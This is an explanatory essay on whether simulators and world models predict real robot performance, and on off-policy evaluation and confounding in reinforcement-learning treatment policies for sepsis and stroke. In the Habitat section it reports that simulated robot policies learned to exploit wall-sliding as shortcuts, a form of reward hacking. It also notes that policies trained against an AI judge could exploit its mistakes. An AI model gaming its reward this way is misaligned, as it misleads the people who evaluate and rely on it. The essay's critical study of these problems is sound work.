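A developer choosing between two policies can use a simulator with the wrong success rates, provided that it puts the policies in the right order. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, therefore proposed judging simulators by how well they predict real comparisons, and not by how realistic they look. For policies $i=1,\dots,n$ with simulated scores $s_i$ and real scores $r_i$, their sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

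$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are no guide to real ones. Take four policies with invented success rates:

| Policy | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
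| C | 70% | 35% |
| D | 60% | 30% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality. But the simulated success rates are on average 37.5 percentage points too high. If D is a policy before some further training and A is the same policy afterwards, the training gained 30 points in simulation and 15 in reality, so the simulation is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size by a factor of two. A customer who needs 80 per cent reliability would find two suitable policies in simulation and none in reality.

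Kadian and colleagues measured how well results in Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in 2019, correlated with results on a physical robot. They used rewards to train nine policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. Then they set up cardboard obstacles in a real room, scanned the room in 3D to make a simulated copy, and tested every policy on the same trips in both. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

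With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a second score, which also penalises detours, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Part of the cause was a form of reward hacking. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and the policies had learned to take shortcuts this way. The real robot stops when it touches something. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated results best matched real ones with sliding turned off and, as in the competition, no random error. The correlation for success rose to 0.84. For the score that penalises detours, it rose to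 0.88, with 5 pairs in the wrong order.

The adjustment also brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones. On the second score, the nine policies averaged 0.57 in the real room. The published figures give a simulated average of 0.67 with the competition's settings and 0.52 after the adjustment, so the simulator went from overestimating the average by 0.10 to underestimating it by 0.05.

However, the team chose the settings that best matched these nine policies and then reported the match for the same nine, so the result isn't a held-out test. Much of the improvement would probably still hold for other policies, because the only change from the competition's settings was to turn off sliding, which has a good physical justification. More surprisingly, adding movement errors did not improve the match, even though real robots make them. The team suspects that its model of those errors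 was wrong.

### General-purpose robots and learned simulators

Newer robot policies follow written instructions and attempt many different tasks, so a few fixed tests no longer reveal much about them. According to *X2Real* (2026), each real trial can require a robot and often a person to arrange the scene, reset it, watch for danger and judge the result. Researchers have therefore built simulated tests for policies that already run on real robots. *PolaRiS* (2025) builds its tests from scans of real scenes and objects. Other researchers replace the physics program with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) explains that hand-built simulators use simplified physics and capture complex real interactions poorly.

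Simulated results can agree closely with real trials. For picking up objects, the simulated tests in *MolmoSpaces* (2026) had a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared programme for comparing policies on physical robots. For opening and closing things, there were fewer real trials, and the correlation was positive but less certain. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's tests inside a world model and reached a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies, using 100 GPU-hours. Predicted success rates can also be close to real ones, and those in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) differed by 2.41 percentage points on average.

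Correlation can still hide a serious ranking mistake, so many of these studies also report the mean maximum rank violation. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, researchers take each policy, find every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and record the largest real difference in score among those pairs. They then average these differences over all the policies. If the simulator in the invented example had given C 85 per cent instead of 70, it would have placed C above B, whose real success rate is 5 points higher. The violation would be 5 points for B, 5 for C and 0 for the other two, or 2.5 on average. Swapping A and D would produce a much larger average violation.

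World models can overestimate or underestimate how well a policy performs, so no single correction works for all of them. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, while *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained world models tended to underestimate the policies. How a world model ranks policies can also depend on technical settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. When the models used only two computing steps to generate their images, some still ranked the policies in their real order and others did not.

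Simulated scores predict real performance much better when the simulation closely matches the real set-up. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general collection of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so higher simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the simulations copied the real experiments. A figure like RoboWorld's 0.989 is therefore specific to the simulator, tasks and policies tested.

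The correlation also partly reflects how different the policies are. A high correlation is easy to get when some policies nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed, but developers usually want to compare two similar versions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation becomes unstable when real success rates are close together. The number of trials matters for the same reason. RoboWorld's agreement improved with more trials, whereas *Persistent Robot World Models* had only five real attempts for each combination of task and policy.

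A simulator that ranks existing policies correctly may still be a bad place to train new ones with rewards, because policies can learn to exploit its flaws, as they did with the sliding in Habitat. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies with rewards inside a world model, where another AI model judges whether each attempt succeeded. A policy could learn to exploit either model's mistakes. The project therefore also tests its policies on real robot arms, which is the comparison that matters for a claim about training.

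### Why roboticists can check

Robotics researchers can routinely check transfer, largely because they move a finished policy from simulation to a physical robot. Kadian and colleagues switched from the simulated robot to the real one by changing one line of code. They ran the same policy on the same trips and judged success by the same rule, so their comparison nearly met Slough and Tyson's requirement that treatments and measures match. By contrast, a developer who applies a training method to a larger language model has to train that model before comparing results.

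Transfer to a physical robot is also relatively easy to test. The robot already exists, its owners can open it up and measure it, and a trial takes minutes. Failure in a laboratory usually means a dropped cube or a stopped robot, which anyone watching can see. Harm that builds up over months of conversation has none of these advantages. Shared facilities make robot testing easier still. At AutoEval, which *World-Gymnast* used, a second policy resets the scene after each attempt, and *MolmoSpaces* could use real results from RoboArena without running those trials itself.

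Researchers in this field have also begun to measure how well results transfer. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main goal of a world model for testing robots as matching real outcomes rather than producing convincing pictures. Kadian and colleagues had made a similar argument about simulators.

Exact comparisons between simulation and reality can be too laborious. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds simulated tests from existing robot videos, and checking them properly would mean recreating the filmed scenes in a laboratory. Its team did this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. Most published checks also go no further than a laboratory or a prepared arena. Ten or twenty trials there will usually miss rare failures, and a robot that works among cardboard boxes may still fail in a home kitchen.

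## From one hospital's patients to another's

Doctors in an intensive care unit can't try out unproven doses as freely as roboticists can test a policy by running it. Researchers who use rewards to improve medical treatment therefore train policies on the records of past patients, and estimate from similar records how those policies would have performed. They often repeat the estimate with records from other hospitals, which is called external validation, but a policy that passes this test can still be useless or harmful.

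Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. When fluids alone can't maintain the pressure, the patient is in septic shock, for which *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality at over 40 per cent. Doctors disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when, so their records show similar patients being treated differently, and an AI system can learn a policy from those differences.

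### Learning from old records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used 17,083 admissions to one teaching hospital in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A program then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar ones, which served as the states. An action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments. The reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

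The team then counted how often each treatment in each state led to every other state, to discharge or to death. These counts formed a crude simulator of an intensive care unit. An algorithm used them to calculate which treatment in each state led to the highest expected reward, producing a policy called the AI Clinician. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy would choose only among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

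### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from decisions made under another. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate as

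$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_b(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}$$

Here $R_n$ is the total reward for patient $n$, and $N$ is the number of patients. The weight $w_n$ compares the probabilities of each treatment $a$ that the patient received in state $s$ under the new policy $\pi_e$ and under the doctors' behaviour $\pi_b$.

Suppose doctors choose between a low and a high dose twice for each patient, and pick the high dose one time in five. Their records are used to estimate the survival rate under a new policy that always gives the high dose. Among 100 patients, about four will have received the high dose both times. Each of these four has a weight of $(1/0.2)^2=25$, and everybody else has a weight of zero. If survival earns a reward of 1 and three of the four survive, the estimated survival rate is $25\times3/100=75$ per cent. One more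 death among the four would lower it to 50 per cent. If six patients had received two high doses and all of them had survived, the estimate would be 150 per cent.

Weighted importance sampling prevents such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on the same few patients. Researchers measure how few with the effective sample size,

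$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

which in the example is $100^2/(4\times25^2)=4$.

Matching records become rarer as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time at each of 14 steps, about the average length of the AI Clinician's records, only one record in 16,384 would match throughout, and the Boston data left 3,417 admissions for evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a softened policy, which follows the AI Clinician 99 per cent of the time and picks one of the other 24 treatments the rest of the time. This keeps every record's weight above zero, but a single disagreement over a treatment that doctors chose 20 per cent of the time still multiplies the weight by about 0.002.

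A more recent paper, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026), used the records of 500 patients to evaluate a sepsis policy based on a language model. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The paper also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the reward if the new policy takes over from a given state. This method uses every record, but where doctors rarely did what the policy recommends, the model has little data on which to base its predictions. Neither method can compensate for a failure of the overlap condition.

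### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their policy and chose the one with the best lower confidence limit on the Boston patients they had set aside. They then evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere in the United States, using a Philips database. Most of the records were used only for testing, although Wighton wrote in a news article for Imperial College that the system had learned from about 100,000 patients. On the scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17, and would have given them less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

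These values imply an astonishing benefit. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion between a policy's value and its mortality rate $m$,

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\,(100-200\,m)$$

where $T$ is the average number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the AI Clinician's $\gamma$ of 0.99 and 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the actual 16.4. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to little more than 1 per cent. The conversion is only approximate, since the length of 14 steps comes from the Boston records. Still, the paper itself recalls that attempts over 10 to 15 years to find new treatments for sepsis had all failed, so an error in the estimate is a much likelier explanation than a policy that prevents nearly every death.

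Another result in the paper suggested a problem with the estimator. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, asked how it could be better not to treat septic patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited this way, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

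This explains the anomaly but doesn't show that the estimator is reliable. Every policy is scored mainly on patients whose doctors did what it recommends, and those patients may be unusually healthy for reasons other than needing no drugs. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy can avoid being judged on difficult cases by recommending something the doctors didn't do. If those patients die, their deaths lower the doctors' score but barely affect the policy's.

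Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method with 5,366 of the Boston patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected, reasonably, that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single chosen case proves little. However, Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same tendency in policies of their own, which recommended minimal treatment for the very sickest. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. With hardly any untreated patients for comparison, the algorithm concludes that a treatment rarely tried may be better than one with a poor record. (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's creators, were among the authors of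 that study.)

To prevent this, the team restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors had used. They reported in their reply that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, 5 per cent or fewer had received it, so there was little evidence about it.

The learned policy can also depend heavily on how researchers group the patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The policies from the four later runs matched the first on only 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 groups, only 14 per cent of treatments matched the original policy.

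Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in the outside database because the units' records were too incomplete. They defended this as a precaution, since many hospitals had not recorded how fast infusions were running, but it means that the test covered only hospitals with good records. The database also lacked survival at 90 days, so the team used survival to discharge instead, and the test therefore differed from training in both its patients and its outcome. In their reply, they called the system a proof of concept that needs prospective testing, in which researchers would follow patients treated with its help, and they never claimed it was ready for use.

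### A bias that repeats

Testing a policy on another hospital's records can show that an estimate wasn't specific to the first hospital, but not that the policy caused the better outcomes. The results may be confounded, meaning that something influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the records may omit it even if doctors saw it, such as how ill a patient looked.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who look fairly well, of whom 10 per cent will die, and 100 who look very ill, of whom 50 per cent will die. The treatment makes no difference to either group, and nobody records how the patients looked. Doctors do what a policy recommends for 60 of the patients who look well and 20 of those who look ill. Among these 80 patients, 16 die, or 20 per cent. Among the other 120, 44 die, or 37 per cent. The policy seems to prevent many deaths, and it will seem to prevent just as many at any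 other hospital where doctors have the same habits, even though it prevents none at any of them.

Habits of this kind are common, because doctors everywhere treat sicker patients more intensively. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how much they can matter. Using data from 44,894 patients at 20 Korean hospitals, Rhee trained policies for choosing drugs after a stroke. The reward depended mainly on how disabled a patient was after three months. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors on the reward scale under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002).

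A patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee trained a second model to predict outcomes from each patient's condition before treatment, then rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell by 75 per cent to 0.0025, which was not distinguishable from zero. The correction may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee estimated that loss at no more than about 27 per cent, too little to explain the whole fall. Using data from 20 hospitals had not protected the original estimate, because the data from all of them had the same kind of bias.

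### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician study. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate (a sign of poor circulation) and the dose of norepinephrine.

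The policy was trained on data from 3,608 patients at five hospitals in California, then tested on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The test was less varied than the number of hospitals suggests, because 91 per cent of the outside patients came from one hospital in Boston and 18 hospitals in a single Pennsylvania health system. The table compares what doctors did with what the policy recommended. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, and the doses and times are medians for patients who started vasopressin or for whom the policy recommended it.

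| Outside patients | Given vasopressin by doctors | Recommended by the rule | Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min), doctors / rule | Hours after shock began, doctors / rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (3,056) | 49% | 87% | 0.28 / 0.16 | 4 / 5 |
| Pennsylvania (6,251) | 24% | 87% | 0.60 / 0.20 | 6 / 4 |
| 208 other hospitals (910) | 20% | 89% | 0.68 / 0.35 | 6 / 3 |
| All (10,217) | 31% | 87% | 0.37 / 0.20 | 5 / 4 |

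The rule's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 California patients alone, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The team also compared care that matched the rule in a given hour with care that did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91), and they were also lower in all three outside databases.

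CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes this as a 19 per cent reduction compared with usual care. But every patient in the study received usual care, and the comparison is between patients whose care agreed with the rule and those whose care did not. The article also quotes a specialist, Natalie Achamallah, who cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

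How much confounding would it take to explain the result away? Kalimouttou and colleagues answer with an E-value, the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome. For a risk ratio $\rho$ above 1, the formula is

$$E=\rho+\sqrt{\rho(\rho-1)}$$

When deaths are common, the square root of an odds ratio is a common approximation to the risk ratio. Here it gives $\rho=\sqrt{1/0.81}\approx1.11$ and an E-value of 1.46, which matches the published value. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. A factor that made both survival and care matching the rule 27 per cent more likely could therefore be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early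 vasopressin may simply be a sign of more vigilant care. Even a high E-value would not rule out this kind of bias. Rhee's stroke estimate had an E-value of 18.37, but the effect disappeared after correction for severity.

The result also depended on the choice of model, and it was less stable across reasonable training setups than across hospitals. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was also no longer significant when the team used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

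The effect of following the rule seems to depend heavily on existing care. The study found no clear benefit among patients whose doctors had already started vasopressin within 12 hours. Following the rule would also change care differently in each place. It would raise the share of patients on vasopressin by 38 percentage points in Boston but by more than 60 in Pennsylvania, and in Boston the median start would come an hour later. Even if each extra patient benefited equally, the two health systems would see different effects. When the team adjusted the Pennsylvania result for differences between hospitals and between intensive care units, the odds ratio was 0.87 and its interval just included 1. Pearl and Bareinboim's reweighting could account for a different mix of patients, but it needs the causal effect in each group, which confounded records don't provide.

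### What trials can add

A randomised trial avoids this confounding because chance, not a doctor's impression of the patient, decides who gets which treatment. The trials so far offer limited support for the benefit estimated in OVISS. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, a trial with 778 patients in which adding vasopressin to norepinephrine did not improve survival overall. Among less severely ill patients, 26.5 per cent died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7 per cent without it, so the effect may depend on severity. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs with a risk ratio for death of 0.95 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. It describes the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected and advises caution. But these trials tested whether to give the drug at all, and a rule that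 chose the right patients and moment could do better.

It isn't clear that the rule's apparent benefit came from its choice of patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared it with three simple rules, such as waiting until norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three did worse than the doctors. However, each of them starts vasopressin late or only in quite severe cases, so they are weak comparisons for a rule that usually starts it early. The closest the study came to testing a simple early rule was a check for bias that evaluated starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began. This strategy showed no association with mortality. Either the timing has to suit the patient, as the team believes, or the learned rule's apparent benefit has some other cause.

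A large trial called VASSPR addresses part of the question. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate in a random order between two policies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min or waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can show whether starting early helps on average at these hospitals, but it doesn't test the learned rule, which also uses organ function, lactate and the time since shock began. Even if early vasopressin didn't help on average, the rule might still help by picking out the patients who benefit.

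Testing the rule would require randomly deciding which doctors or hospitals receive its recommendations, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomised trials are needed before the rule is used at the bedside. Such a trial would measure the effect of offering the advice, which may be smaller than the effect of following it because doctors could ignore it. Doctors in VASSPR are similarly free to depart from the policy assigned to their hospital. Doctors' willingness to act on the rule is therefore a support factor, a condition for the rule to work, and hospital records can't reveal it.
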